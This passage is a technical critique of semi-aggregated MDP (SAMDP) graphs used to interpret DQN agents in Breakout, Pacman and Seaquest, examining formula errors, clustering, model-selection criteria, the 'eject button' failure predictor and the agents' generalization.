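All three Technion papers that present the model print a plus sign instead: $(I+\gamma^kP)^{-1}r$. This cannot be right. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, derive the standard formula for single steps, which has a minus sign, and show that its inverse matrix has no negative entries. Without negative rewards, there can therefore be no negative values. The same argument works for skills, because the inverse expands into a sum:

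$$(I-M)^{-1}=I+M+M^2+M^3+\dots$$

Multiplying the terms by $r$ gives the reward from the first skill, the discounted reward from the second, and so on. With a plus sign, the expansion is $I-M+M^2-M^3+\dots$, which subtracts the rewards from the second skill, the fourth, and so on.

In the example, the plus sign would make A worth about −0.89 and B about −3.73, even though the only reward is +10. The error would also be large in a game with steady rewards. If every skill lasts 10 steps and earns a reward of 1, the correct value at a discount of 0.99 is about 10.5, but the printed formula gives about 0.5.

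The mistake is probably only in the text, because the SAMDP's reported values are close to the DQN's own, and a program with the wrong sign would be unlikely to produce that match. Anyone who reimplements the method from the papers should still correct the sign.

### Why the graph looks random

Many clusters have arrows leading to several other clusters, even though the emulator adds no randomness and the agent rarely moves at random. Zahavy and colleagues give two reasons for this.

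The random moves add up. When a skill lasts 60 decisions, or four seconds, more than 95% of its runs include at least one random move. Most of these moves probably don't change where the agent ends up, but a badly timed one can make it lose the ball.

The other reason is that a cluster can contain several different situations. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a small deterministic example. From a starting state, action $a$ leads to state 2a and action $b$ leads to state 2b. If the agent then takes action $a$, it always reaches state 3 from 2a and state 4 from 2b. If 2a and 2b are merged into one state, the same action sometimes leads to 3 and sometimes to 4, and an observer can predict which only by knowing the previous action. The reward becomes unpredictable in the same way, because one of the two moves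 earns 1 and the other earns nothing.

The merged model has lost the Markov property, and an SAMDP can lose it in the same way. Baram and colleagues do not claim their model is Markovian and regard it as a human-readable approximation.

In the two invented games, the agent goes to B whenever it starts in A, and to C when it returns to A from B. The graph uses the same transition probabilities for every visit to A, so it gives the path A, B, A, B a probability of $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}$, or about 22%, though neither game contains that path.

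The chance of repeating this loop lowers the computed values. We can check them against the games by discounting the 10 points by the number of steps from each entry into a cluster until the agent reaches C. This gives averages of about 6.10 for A and 7.00 for B, compared with 5.67 and 6.12 from the graph.

Splitting A into two clusters, one for the start and one for the return from B, removes the discrepancy. Each new cluster then has a single successor, and the value of B is 7.00. This is the same repair as mirroring the return journey in the maze. To test a real SAMDP for this problem, one can sort the departures from a cluster by where the agent came from. If the frequencies of the next clusters differ clearly between these groups, the cluster probably combines several situations, since random moves alone would be less likely to produce such a pattern.

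*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the problem as partial observability. Someone who knows only the cluster has to infer from the history which original state the agent is probably in. The paper derives conditions under which merged states keep the Markov property and turns them into a training objective. The Technion procedure has no comparable objective. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods, and K-means with a window forms compact clusters that change slowly over time, but a compact cluster can still contain states with different futures.

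The estimated probabilities also depend on which states the agent visited. If half the recorded visits to a cluster began in one situation and half in another, the graph weights the outcomes of the two situations equally. Different proportions would give different probabilities, even if the agent acted identically in each situation.

This limits how far one can use the graph for planning. Sutton and colleagues note that a plan made with options over the original states achieves its predicted value if the option models are correct, but that plans made over merged states generally have no such guarantee. So even if every frequency in an SAMDP were exactly right, the agent might not be able to follow a route through the graph that has a high computed value.

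### The Breakout and Pacman graphs

Ben Zrihem and colleagues published graphs for Breakout and Pacman. They drew each graph on top of the t-SNE map, with each cluster at the average position of its points. They also tried general graph layout methods, including one that treats the arrows as springs, but found the t-SNE placement clearer. Arrows mark the skills, and the numbers beside them are the estimated probabilities.

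Each cluster appears as a *mean image*, the pixel-by-pixel average of its frames. An object in the same place in every frame looks sharp, while one that moves fades. For example, a ball that appears equally often in 50 positions would have 2% of its usual brightness at each.

In Ben Zrihem and colleagues' 20-cluster Breakout graph, cluster 10 has one main outgoing transition, and its mean image shows the agent digging the tunnel on the left. Clusters 6 and 16 have more transitions and confusing mean images. Similarly, in Pacman, the agent is at the top left of the maze in cluster 19 and at the bottom right in cluster 9, while clusters 0 and 2 have more transitions and less distinct images.

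Ben Zrihem and colleagues interpret a sharp image with few transitions as a sign of a well-defined skill. Random moves could add transitions even if a cluster's frames looked alike, but a blurred image suggests that the cluster merges quite different positions, some of which may lead to different clusters.

An averaged image can be blurred even when the agent plays well and follows a clear rule. If an agent always keeps the paddle under the ball, for example, the average of its frames would show both smeared across the screen. A sharp image shows where things are, but not which action the agent takes. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that the SAMDP reveals little about the policy within a skill.

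On the hand-labelled map, the agent moved among three clusters until the tunnel was open. Baram and colleagues find evidence of the same tunnel-digging skill in the transitions between four clusters of their automatic graph, and Zahavy and colleagues report that their automatic clusters agree with the manual ones and recover most of the hierarchy. This agreement is encouraging because the algorithm had no access to the tunnel feature or any other knowledge of the game. But the manual and automatic methods both used t-SNE maps of the DQN's hidden states, so t-SNE's distortions can affect both in the same way, and the researchers judged the agreement by eye.

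The two methods also define skills differently. In the manual analysis, digging the tunnel is one skill with a definite end. In the SAMDP, a skill ends whenever the agent enters another cluster, so digging becomes a series of skills that the agent may repeat several times. Suppose the agent always needs four rounds to open the tunnel. If the clusters don't distinguish the rounds, the graph shows a 1/4 chance of finishing after each one. The average is still four rounds, but with these probabilities digging would take longer than that about 32% of the time. Including the value as a coordinate may reduce this problem, because the value rises as the tunnel nears completion and can help separate early rounds from late ones.

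All three papers emphasise that the graphs contain few arrows. Ben Zrihem and colleagues take this to mean that the clusters are well located in time. For Pacman, Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the agent spends long periods in definite parts of the state space. The histogram of when the agent takes each bonus brick independently supports this conclusion.

Even without skills, though, there would probably be few arrows. An agent that moves across a map in small steps can pass only into neighbouring clusters, and regions of a flat map have fewer than six neighbours on average, however many regions there are. With twenty clusters, each would therefore typically have at most about six successors out of a possible 19. This limit is only approximate for the SAMDP, which also uses the value and allows jumps across the map, but removing rare transitions leaves even fewer arrows.

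In Pacman, the rules add to the effect because bricks do not come back. An agent cannot return to a cluster in which many more bricks remain, so the graph would tend to run in one direction for any player. The sharp mean images are more informative, since the rules do not force the agent to be in the same part of the maze each time a certain number of bricks remains. As with the manual map, though, a cluster that comes mostly from one stretch of play would also give a sharp image.

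A graph of Seaquest would have been useful. The right behaviour at a given screen position depends on whether the agent is carrying a diver, much as the right move from a square in the maze depends on whether the agent is on its way out or back. If the clusters separated these situations, surfacing to refuel would appear as a skill that starts only from clusters with a diver on board. Otherwise, the agent would seem to surface at random in the graph.

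Baram and colleagues also warn that the clustering determines the skills, so any fault in the clusters carries over to the skills. Even when the clusters have no faults, splitting one in two turns one skill into several, although the agent's play has not changed.

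## Choosing a model and testing it against the agent

Clustering the same recordings can produce many different graphs, because k-means starts from random centres and the result also depends on the number of clusters and the width of the time window. The Technion group therefore built many candidate SAMDPs, chose one by numerical criteria, and compared it with the agent's values and scores.

Ben Zrihem and colleagues made 160 attempts at each of their 20-cluster graphs and kept the one with the lowest entropy. Baram and colleagues then searched all 77 combinations of 15 to 25 clusters and windows from $w=1$ to $w=7$. The narrowest window covers three decisions, or a fifth of a second, and the widest a full second. Baram and colleagues found graphs with more than 25 clusters too cumbersome to analyse and graphs with fewer than 15 too simple. The range of cluster counts therefore reflects what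 a person can read and is weak evidence of how many situations the DQN distinguishes.

### Four criteria

The *value mean square error* (VMSE) measures how well the graph reproduces the DQN's own estimates of future reward:

$$\mathrm{VMSE}=\frac{\|v^{DQN}-v^{SAMDP}\|}{\|v^{DQN}\|}$$

Here $v^{SAMDP}$ lists each cluster's value computed from the graph, and $v^{DQN}$ lists the DQN's average value over the states in each cluster. A lower score is better. The formula is a ratio of two lengths and contains no mean, despite its name.

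*Inertia* measures how tightly the states lie around the cluster centres:

$$I=\sum_t \min_j \|x_t-\mu_j\|^2$$

Lower inertia means more compact clusters. The time window sometimes assigns a state to a cluster whose centre is not the nearest, but the formula always uses the distance to the nearest centre. The formula therefore slightly understates how spread out the clusters in the graph are.

The *entropy* of the transitions is low when each cluster usually leads to the same next cluster. Baram and colleagues also used this entropy as a penalty in one variant of the clustering.

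The *intensity factor* compares moves within clusters with moves between them. Baram and colleagues divide the first by the second, so larger is better, while Zahavy and colleagues do the reverse, so smaller is better. Both versions favour long skills, but combining one paper's formula with the other's sorting direction favours the shortest skills.

The formula printed in 2016 has another problem:

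$$F=\sum_j\frac{P_{jj}}{\sum_i P_{ji}}$$

$P_{jj}$ has to be the probability of staying in cluster $j$ for one more decision, since the SAMDP's own transition matrix contains only departures. The printed denominator sums the probabilities of staying and leaving, so it always equals 1, and a cluster with an average visit of $L$ decisions contributes $1-1/L$ to the score. Twenty clusters with average visits of 10 decisions score 18, and 25 clusters with average visits of 8 decisions score about 21.9, so the graph with shorter skills scores higher because it has more clusters. The description in words suggests that the denominator should count only departures. Each cluster would then contribute $L-1$, and the graph with longer skills would score higher, with 180 against 175.

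The group motivates these criteria by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest model that explains the data. A more common way to apply it is to choose the model with the highest *likelihood* (the probability it gives the data) after subtracting a penalty for complexity. Hallak, Di-Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Model Selection in Markovian Processes*, which the SAMDP papers follow, showed how this can fail. In their example, a process with three states always moves to one of the other two with equal probability. One state gives a reward of 0 and the others give 1. The correct model gives each observed move a probability of 0.5. A single-state model that treats the rewards as random draws gives each observed reward a probability of about 0.53 on average, so this method chooses it over the correct model.

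After 100 steps, the wrong model has almost 300 times the likelihood of the correct one, although it allows two zero rewards in a row, which never occur. The complexity penalty doesn't help, because the wrong model is also simpler. Hallak and colleagues proposed other criteria and proved that, under certain conditions and with enough data, these select the correct model if it is among the candidates. The SAMDP papers contain no such proof for their four criteria.

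### Combining the rankings

The four criteria have different units, so adding them up would require weights. The Technion group instead ranks the 77 configurations on each criterion. It compares the top entry of each list, then the top two, and so on, until one configuration appears in all four.

A configuration appears in all four lists as soon as they are long enough to include its worst rank. The procedure therefore chooses the configuration with the best worst rank, as in this invented example:

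| Configuration | VMSE | Inertia | Entropy | Intensity factor | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 clusters, $w=3$ | 9 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 25 clusters, $w=1$ | 2 | 1 | 30 | 41 | 41 |
| 15 clusters, $w=7$ | 20 | 60 | 1 | 2 | 60 |

The first configuration to enter the overlap is selected, even though it doesn't lead on any criterion. Ranks don't show how large the differences are, so a configuration in twelfth place could be almost as good as the one in first or much worse. Several configurations can also enter the overlap at the same time, and neither paper gives a rule for ties.

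For Breakout, Baram and colleagues plotted the criteria against one another and found a trade-off between space and time. A narrow window gives compact clusters, but the agent moves between them often, which complicates the graph. Widening the window keeps the agent in each cluster for longer but spreads the clusters out on the map. The stronger the trade-off, the more of a compromise the selected configuration is. If two criteria ranked the 77 configurations in exactly opposite orders, their lists would first overlap at 39th place, in the middle of both.

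### Random clusters are easy to beat

To check that the chosen graph was better than chance, the group compared it with 10,000 SAMDPs built from random clusters. None scored better on any of the four criteria.

This result does not make the p-value zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain that if $b$ out of $m$ random data sets do at least as well as the real one, the exact p-value is

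$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

which gives about 0.0001 here. The number is small, but it only rules out that the chosen clusters are as bad as random ones.

Random clusters do badly on every criterion for reasons that have little to do with the DQN. If each state gets one of 20 labels at random, the next state has a different label 95% of the time, so nearly all visits last a single decision and the procedure discards them as flickers. After the remaining visits, each of the 19 other clusters follows about 5% of the time. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the usual rules would remove nearly every arrow. Inertia is also close to its maximum, because every random cluster covers the whole map and has its centre near the middle.

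Almost any grouping that keeps consecutive moments together would have lower entropy and longer visits than the random clusters. For example, one could ignore the hidden states and cut each game into 20 equal stretches of time. The visits would be long, and the entropy would be zero because each stretch leads only to the next, but these clusters would contain no information about what the DQN has learned.

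Permutation tests assume that, if there is no effect, the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, but consecutive game states are far from independent. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare brain activity with slowly changing quantities. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* shows that slow changes can produce large correlations between unrelated signals. It proposes comparing a neuron with values from other recording sessions as well as its own, which gives significance thresholds well above the standard ones.

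*Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, a study of monkeys, uses a related method. The researchers slide the whole sequence of labels along the recording, which preserves the long runs of equal labels but breaks their connection with the data. Sliding the cluster labels this way would test an SAMDP's inertia and VMSE more fairly, but it would barely change the entropy or the intensity factor, which depend only on the order of the labels. A better comparison for those two criteria would be to run the same frames through an untrained network and apply the full procedure to its hidden states.

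### Comparing the graph's values with the DQN's

The researchers also tested the chosen model's consistency in three ways. In one test, they compared each cluster's value in the SAMDP with the average of the DQN's values for the states in that cluster. The two were very similar, and the researchers concluded that the model fits the data well.

Some of this agreement comes from the clustering, which already groups states partly by the DQN's value. If the DQN estimates future reward reasonably well, grouping states by value also groups them by the reward that follows, so the graph's values rise and fall with the DQN's. The selection procedure also favours models with a low VMSE, which partly explains a good match on the same recordings.

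Hallak and colleagues similarly warn that if researchers build the states from the dynamics of a process and then estimate those dynamics from the same data, the two steps are statistically dependent and the result may not generalize. In their experiments, they built the states from one part of the data and evaluated them on another.

This agreement is not guaranteed, because the SAMDP's values come from recorded rewards, transitions and durations. If the DQN doubled all its value estimates without changing its play, the clusters would be the same after rescaling, and so would the SAMDP's values. If the two had matched perfectly before, the VMSE would rise from 0 to 0.5. The test can thus detect a DQN that is systematically too optimistic.

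VMSE is less good at detecting whether the graph distinguishes the clusters. Suppose half the clusters have a DQN value of 4 and the other half have 6. A model that gives every cluster a value of 5 doesn't distinguish them at all, yet its VMSE is only about 0.2. Reporting the VMSE of such a constant model as a baseline would show how much the graph improves on it.

A model can have a low VMSE even when it fails to distinguish between different situations. In the example with two invented games, the graph's values for A and B were too low because A combined two situations. Yet with C fixed at 10, the VMSE against the games' values at entry is only about 7%.

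The SAMDP's values and the DQN's also refer to different moments. The SAMDP discounts over a whole visit, so its value applies when the agent enters a cluster. The DQN's average covers all the states in the visit, including those just before the agent leaves. In the invented games, averaging the true values over all states gives about 6.41 for A and 7.37 for B, so even a model with the correct values at entry would have a VMSE of about 3%.

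A more direct test would compare both sets of values with the discounted reward the agent later collected in games not used for the clustering. In Seaquest, for example, the DQN's values are suspiciously low just before refuelling, so a graph that correctly predicted the reward there would get a worse VMSE than one that reproduced the DQN's error.

### Do greedy choices go with high scores?

Another test uses the graph to choose a route. From each cluster $i$, the *greedy* choice is the skill with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next cluster:

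$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(c_i)=\arg\max_j\left(R_{ij}+\gamma^{k_{ij}}V_j\right)$$

In the example with two games, the skill from A to C takes two steps and is worth $0.9^2\times 10=8.1$. The skill from A to B takes three steps and is worth $0.9^3\times 6.12\approx 4.46$. The greedy choice in A is therefore to go straight to C.

But the agent took this route only after visiting B. If the route exists only after that visit, an agent at the start of the game could not follow the advice, however well it played.

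The Technion group measured how often the agent left each cluster by the greedy choice in each game, without making it follow those choices. They then correlated this share with the game's total reward. The correlation was positive for most clusters, which they took as support for the model.

How strongly "most" correlations being positive supports a relationship depends on how many were positive. If there were no relationship and the clusters were independent, at least 11 of 20 correlations would be positive about 41% of the time, and at least 15 about 2% of the time. But all the correlations use the same games, so the clusters are not independent, and large numbers of positive results are more likely by chance than this calculation suggests.

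A positive correlation also doesn't show that the greedy choice caused the higher score. In Breakout, a transition from digging the tunnel to having the ball above the wall leads to a high value, so it will often be the greedy choice. The agent also scores more in games where it finishes the tunnel. The correlation would then be positive even if the agent always tried to dig and some games ended before it succeeded.

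The invented games show how the correlation can also have the wrong sign. In the first game, the agent goes from A to B to C and never makes the greedy choice in A. In the second, it makes that choice in one of its two departures from A, but reaches C three steps later. The discounted reward from the start is 5.9 for the first game and 4.3 for the second. The greedy choice occurs in the game with the lower reward because the agent has the chance to make it only after returning to A.

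For the remaining consistency test, the researchers ranked the games by reward and built two transition matrices, $T^+$ from the $k$ best games and $T^-$ from the $k$ worst. The matrix of greedy choices correlated more strongly with $T^+$ than with $T^-$ for various values of $k$.

The 2016 versions used the same games to compute both the greedy choices and the matrices. A high-scoring game raises the estimated value of the routes it takes, so some resemblance would appear even if the scores were due to luck. In 2017, Zahavy and colleagues removed this circularity by computing the greedy choices from training games and the two matrices from separate test games, which makes this test the strongest of the three. It still can't distinguish good choices from progress through the game, since a game that ends early has no transitions between the later clusters.

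The gap between the two correlations matters more than either correlation alone. Most pairs of clusters have no transition between them, in good or bad games, and these shared zeros can make any two matrices from the same map correlate. The gap must eventually disappear as $k$ grows, because $T^+$ and $T^-$ are identical once each includes every game.

### The eject button

The most practical test is whether the SAMDP can be used to warn that a game is going badly. The researchers had *shared autonomy* in mind, in which a person takes over from a machine at critical moments, as a pilot does from an autopilot.

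Zahavy and colleagues built an SAMDP from 100 training games and used the best and worst of them to estimate $T^+$ and $T^-$. They then followed 60 test games, assigning each state to the nearest cluster. As soon as the sequence of transitions in a game became more likely under the matrix for bad games, they stopped the game:

$$\prod_t T^-(c_t,c_{t+1})>\prod_t T^+(c_t,c_{t+1})$$

Here $c_t$ is the $t$-th cluster that the agent visits. They called this pressing the eject button. Baram and colleagues report the average scores:

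| Game | All 60 games | Games not stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The rule can stop a game on very little evidence. Suppose that from a certain cluster, the agent goes to B 80% of the time and to C 20% of the time in good games, and to each half the time in bad games. If the first departure is to C, its likelihood is 0.5 under the bad matrix and 0.2 under the good one, so the rule stops the game immediately. It would stop one in five good games this way. If the agent instead goes to B twice and then to C, the likelihoods are 0.125 and 0.128, and the game continues. Whether the same three departures lead to a stop therefore depends on their order.

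A higher threshold would reduce false alarms. If good games really followed $T^+$, the chance that the bad likelihood ever became $c$ times as large as the good one would be at most $1/c$ (Ville's inequality). Waiting for a ratio of 20 would limit false alarms to 5% of good games. The threshold of 1 that the researchers used gives no such limit. Transitions that never occurred in the best training games cause another problem. Their estimated probability under $T^+$ is zero, so a single one is enough to stop the game.

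### Higher averages without better play

The higher averages cover only the games that the rule did not stop. The agent played exactly as before, and nobody took over the stopped games. If four games score 100, 200, 400 and 500, leaving out the lowest raises the average from 300 to about 367, though no game's score has changed. Baram and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a performance gain, and Zahavy and colleagues write that the model can help to improve the policy without retraining.

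The experiment therefore measures how well the rule predicts failure. The stopped games would have scored less on average than the others, but how useful this is depends on how many games the rule stopped, which the papers do not report.

The averages set a lower limit on how many games the rule stopped. The 60 Breakout games scored about 17,580 points in total. The games that weren't stopped averaged 400, so there were at most 44 of them, allowing for rounding, and the rule stopped at least 16. The same calculation gives at least 11 stopped games in Seaquest and 3 in Pacman. These limits assume that every stopped game would have scored almost nothing, so the true numbers are probably higher. If the rule stopped half the Breakout games, those games would have averaged 186 points, and stopping them would have lost almost a third of all the points. In Pacman, the stopped half would have averaged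 219 against 241 for the rest, too small a difference to call those games failures.

The small Pacman gain could also be chance. To check, one can repeatedly leave out the same number of games at random and count how often the average of the rest rises as much. Phipson and Smyth's formula then gives the p-value. The test works much better on whole games than on single states, because the random moves in one game do not affect the next.

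Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report the missing quantities in *StopLoss*, where they trained small language models to monitor coding agents and stop runs that were likely to fail. In one setting, 144 of 213 runs would have solved their task without the monitor. The monitor stopped about 30 of the 69 failing runs, but also about 40 of the successful ones. The success rate was about 73% among the runs it did not stop, compared with 68% for all runs. The agent therefore improved by the eject experiment's measure, even though it solved about 40 fewer tasks. Stopping can still be worthwhile when computing time is expensive, and in this setting the cost per solved task fell by 24%. Liang and colleagues report the lost successes alongside the savings because early stopping can lower an agent's success rate without anyone noticing.

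The eject rule checks the game after every transition, and repeated checks add to the risk of stopping a good game. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that if two checks each let 98% of successful runs continue, together they may let through only 96%. They therefore set a target for the share of successful runs that survive all the checks, and calculate how much data it takes to guarantee that target. If half the 60 test games counted as good and the eject rule had stopped none of them, the results would still guarantee, with 95% confidence, only that about 90% of good games survive.

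### The missing baseline

Even a well-measured eject rule would not show whether the SAMDP is needed. The DQN already estimates future reward at every decision, so the obvious alternative is to stop when this value stays low. Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023) note in *Asking for Help* that a reinforcement learning agent can predict failure by applying a threshold to its state values. They added a value estimate to a door-opening robot trained by imitation and had it ask for help when the value stayed at or below −0.15 for two seconds.

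In more than 2,000 real runs, this simple rule caught 81% of failures, and 86% of its alarms were correct. It also did better than a classifier trained to label each frame as part of a success or a failure. Catching 97% of failures was possible, but with 57% false positives. Neither of these rates is reported for the eject experiment.

Comparing the SAMDP with a value-only rule is especially important because the value is one of the SAMDP's clustering coordinates. Low-value clusters may be common in bad games simply because the DQN already predicts little reward. If a threshold on the value predicts failure equally well, the clusters and transitions add nothing to the warning. A rule based on the transitions might do better, for example in states where the DQN's values are wrong.

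The running score is another simple predictor, because the final score includes every point the agent has already earned. A game that is far behind the others after a minute is likely to finish behind them. The SAMDP may pick up the running score indirectly. In Breakout, for example, its clusters partly reflect how much of the wall is gone, and therefore how many points the agent has scored. The number of lives left and the time played could also predict the final score without access to the hidden layer. Liang and colleagues included a baseline that used only the number of steps, and it performed close to chance for coding agents. It might work better in Atari, where surviving longer usually brings more points.

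A linear classifier on the 512 activations would test whether the hidden state contains information about upcoming failure that the graph lacks. Ruan and colleagues used such classifiers on the hidden states of language-model agents and could predict failure from the first round of interaction. A detector given only the agent's behaviour was barely better than chance at that point, and adding its features to the hidden states did not improve prediction.

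For a fair comparison, each rule should stop the same number of games at about the same time. The measure should be the reward still to come, since stopping a game does not change the points already earned. To test whether the eject button improves play, one could save the emulator's state at each alarm, continue the game from there once with the DQN and once with a person or another agent in control, and check whether the replacement scores more.

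## What the clusters reveal about how the agent chooses actions

On the Seaquest map, states with a diver on board lie apart from states without one. The explanation that the agent surfaces because it has a diver combines three claims. The first is that the hidden state contains the distinction, so that someone could tell from the 512 activations whether a diver is on board. The second is that the network uses the distinction, so that changing this part of the hidden state would change the action. The third is that the policy follows the analyst's rule, "surface only with a diver", even in situations that the recording doesn't include.

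A t-SNE map is mainly evidence of what the network's hidden state contains. The network can encode the score digits without using them to choose actions. It can also use the picture of a diver without following the rule an analyst infers, for example if the agent surfaces only when that picture appears at a familiar point in a familiar game. In Seaquest, the agent's behaviour gives some evidence that it uses this information, but recorded play cannot show what it would do in positions it never reached.

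### Two hidden units and two actions

A very small network shows why distance on a map is a poor guide to the choice of action. It has two hidden units, $x$ and $y$, and two actions:

$$Q(\text{left})=10x+0.1y,\qquad Q(\text{right})=10x-0.1y$$

| Hidden state | Q(left) | Q(right) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.05) | 10.005 | 9.995 | left |
| (1, −0.05) | 9.995 | 10.005 | right |
| (2, 0.05) | 20.005 | 19.995 | left |

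The states (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05) are only 0.1 apart and have the same value, so they would share a place and a colour on the map. Yet the agent goes left in one and right in the other. The states (1, 0.05) and (2, 0.05) are ten times as far apart and differ in value by 10, but the agent goes left in both. (A rectified unit cannot be negative, but adding 1 to $y$ in every state and adjusting the constants gives the same action values.)

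Subtracting one action value from the other leaves $0.2y$. The unit $x$ cancels, although it accounts for nearly all the distance between states. For two actions $a$ and $a'$ of a real DQN, the difference is

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')=(w_a-w_{a'})\cdot h(s)+b_a-b_{a'}$$

Most directions in the hidden layer have no effect on the action values, and therefore none on which action ranks highest, but they still count towards the distances t-SNE starts from.

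The network is trained to predict future reward, and often most of that reward doesn't depend on the agent's next action. Much of its hidden state can therefore be expected to encode information that doesn't affect the next move. In the Pong rally, for example, the action values were almost equal while the ball was far away. The agent still took the highest-valued action, however small its lead, so an upward drift of the paddle at such a moment may reflect only an estimation error. The choice mattered only when the ball came close, and a map coloured by value would hardly have shown that change.

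One could colour the map by the best action, or by the gap between the two highest action values. The Technion recordings already contain these numbers. If the states in a cluster shared a best action wherever the gap was large, we would learn more about the agent's choices from the cluster than from its average value.

The SAMDP doesn't fill this gap, because Baram and colleagues leave the policy within a skill unspecified. They also leave open whether skills that start in different clusters are the same behaviour. Two Breakout agents could therefore have identical graphs even if one followed the ball and the other repeated a memorised series of paddle movements, and someone would have to change the game to tell them apart.

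### Amidar with a few lines filled in

Witty and colleagues made such changes in Amidar, where the player walks along a grid of 88 line segments and earns a reward the first time it completes each one. Touching one of the five enemies ends the game. The researchers rebuilt Amidar so that they could reposition its objects, and trained a later version of the DQN on it from a fixed starting position.

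They then started the trained agent on boards it could not have encountered during training. Each board had one small change: one to four segments already filled in, an extra segment, one to four missing enemies, an enemy up to 20 steps further along its path, or a new starting position for the player. Most of these changes barely made the game harder. Agents trained on the altered boards from the start earned 74% to 94% of the usual reward, except on boards with missing enemies, where they earned only 14%.

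The agent from the normal board did much worse. In one example, filling in a single segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though the board was closer to completion. On boards with filled segments or a new starting position, it mostly stood still and often ended the game without completing any segments. It also overestimated how much reward it would get.

The researchers measured how far the last-layer activations for these altered boards were from those for training states. The boards on which the agent did worst tended to be the farthest away. The hidden state reflected the change, but the network had not learned how to play the altered boards. An ordinary map would not reveal this weakness, because it contains only states from normal play. Even if someone added the altered boards, t-SNE might place them at the edge of a familiar cluster.

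More varied training made the agent less brittle, so the network design alone does not explain the brittleness. An agent that began every training game with 50 random actions scored almost twice as high on the altered boards. The study covers one game and a later network, so the agents on the Technion maps may have been more robust, although they also learned in a deterministic emulator.

Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure of generalization that one can compute from the hidden states themselves. If $\Phi$ is the table of hidden states, with one row for each of $S$ states, its *effective dimension* is

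$$d_{\text{eff}}=S\,\max_i\|P_\Phi e_i\|^2$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of zeros with a 1 for state $i$, and $P_\Phi$ projects it onto the patterns of values that a weighted sum of the hidden units can produce. The squared length is 1 if the units can single out state $i$ completely, in which case the values of other states can't help predict its value. For 120,000 states and 512 independent units, the effective dimension lies between 512, the best case for generalization, and 120,000, the worst. A single state unlike all others is enough to raise it to 120,000, whereas t-SNE would tend to hide that state. Le Lan and colleagues found that the measure correlates with how well Atari agents perform. However, it doesn't show whether the agent will choose the right action, because it concerns values.

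### Clear clusters in a network that memorised

If blurred clusters were the main problem, a network with clear clusters should be easier to understand. Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, built one in which the clusters are part of the computation. Its convolutional layers feed a layer of 256 numbers, $h(s)$. For each action, the network also learns a set of *keys*, vectors of the same length, and each key $k_i$ has a fixed value $v_i$, usually between −25 and 25. A key acts as a cluster centre for states in which the action should bring that much reward. The network weights the keys by their similarity to the hidden state and averages their values:

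$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{h(s)\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{h(s)\cdot k_j}},\qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

If "right" has a weight of 0.9 on a key worth 25 and 0.1 on a key worth 15, its action value is 24.

On t-SNE maps of Space Invaders, Qbert and Ms. Pacman, the states formed well-separated clusters around the keys for different actions. On a map of Ms. Pacman from a Double DQN, which has no keys, the states did not separate well. This difference is partly due to the training objective, which pushes the network with keys to concentrate its weights on a few of them. The Double DQN's hidden state may therefore still contain information about actions that its map doesn't show, in directions with little variation, like $y$ in the two-unit network.

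The network also learned to reconstruct the screen from its hidden state, so Annasamy and Sycara could turn the keys into pictures. In Ms. Pacman, the pictures showed yellow blobs in many places, which the researchers interpreted as remembered positions of Pacman that each trigger a certain action. To test this, they chose actions by comparing the current screen with the pictures and checked how often these actions matched the agent's.

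The keys determine the action values by design, but the pictures that a person can read from them predicted at best about 31% of the agent's moves, compared with 11% for random guesses among nine actions. Random guessing is too easy a baseline, because three actions made up nearly 65% of the moves. Always guessing the most common one would be right more than a fifth of the time.

Annasamy and Sycara then changed the games by hand. They placed an extra pellet beside a route that the Ms. Pacman agent had taken in training. The agent left the pellet and continued along its old route. The Space Invaders agent had learned to clear a triangle of ships by shooting from the far left. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent tried the same approach and failed.

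The network was confident in its first moves past the pellet, which led the researchers to suspect that the hidden state hadn't captured the pellet. The hidden state may instead have captured it in a way that didn't influence the weights, and their test can't distinguish the two. The examples are also few and hand-picked, and they come from a lightly trained network. After 10 million frames of training, it scored 979 in Space Invaders, while a Double DQN trained on 200 million scored about 2,500. Still, the examples show that well-separated clusters can occur alongside memorised play.

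### Does the DQN contain a model of the game?

Baram and colleagues make a much stronger claim in the title of their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*. They start from the internal model principle in control theory, which they sum up as "Every good key must be a model of the lock it opens". They take this to mean that any system that solves a control task must contain a part that can predict how the task will unfold. They conclude that DQNs must have learned such a model without being trained to, because DQNs solve Atari games, and they identify that model with the SAMDP.

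A network cannot estimate future reward well without some information about what will happen. In Breakout, the DQN's value estimate rose to about 21 when the ball was about to break through the wall, before it had hit the bricks at the top. The agent also does more than replay one successful game. Because 5% of its actions are random, it makes about 225 random moves in five minutes of play and has to recover from the harmful ones.

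But predicting reward requires less knowledge than predicting the game, so a network can learn the right value for a state without being able to predict the next screen. For example, a guaranteed reward 69 decisions away and a 50% chance of an immediate reward both have a value of about 0.5, although they are very different futures.

In control theory, the principle applies only to systems that keep working under a range of outside disturbances. The Amidar agent did not meet this condition, because it failed when a few lines were already filled in. In a deterministic game, an agent can score well by learning good responses to the situations it usually encounters.

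A good fit shows that the SAMDP describes the agent's play, but the network may compute nothing like it. The network supplies the hidden states and values behind the clusters, while the researchers calculate the transition probabilities by counting recorded moves. If an agent had memorised its games, those counts would still produce an accurate graph, perhaps an especially tidy one.

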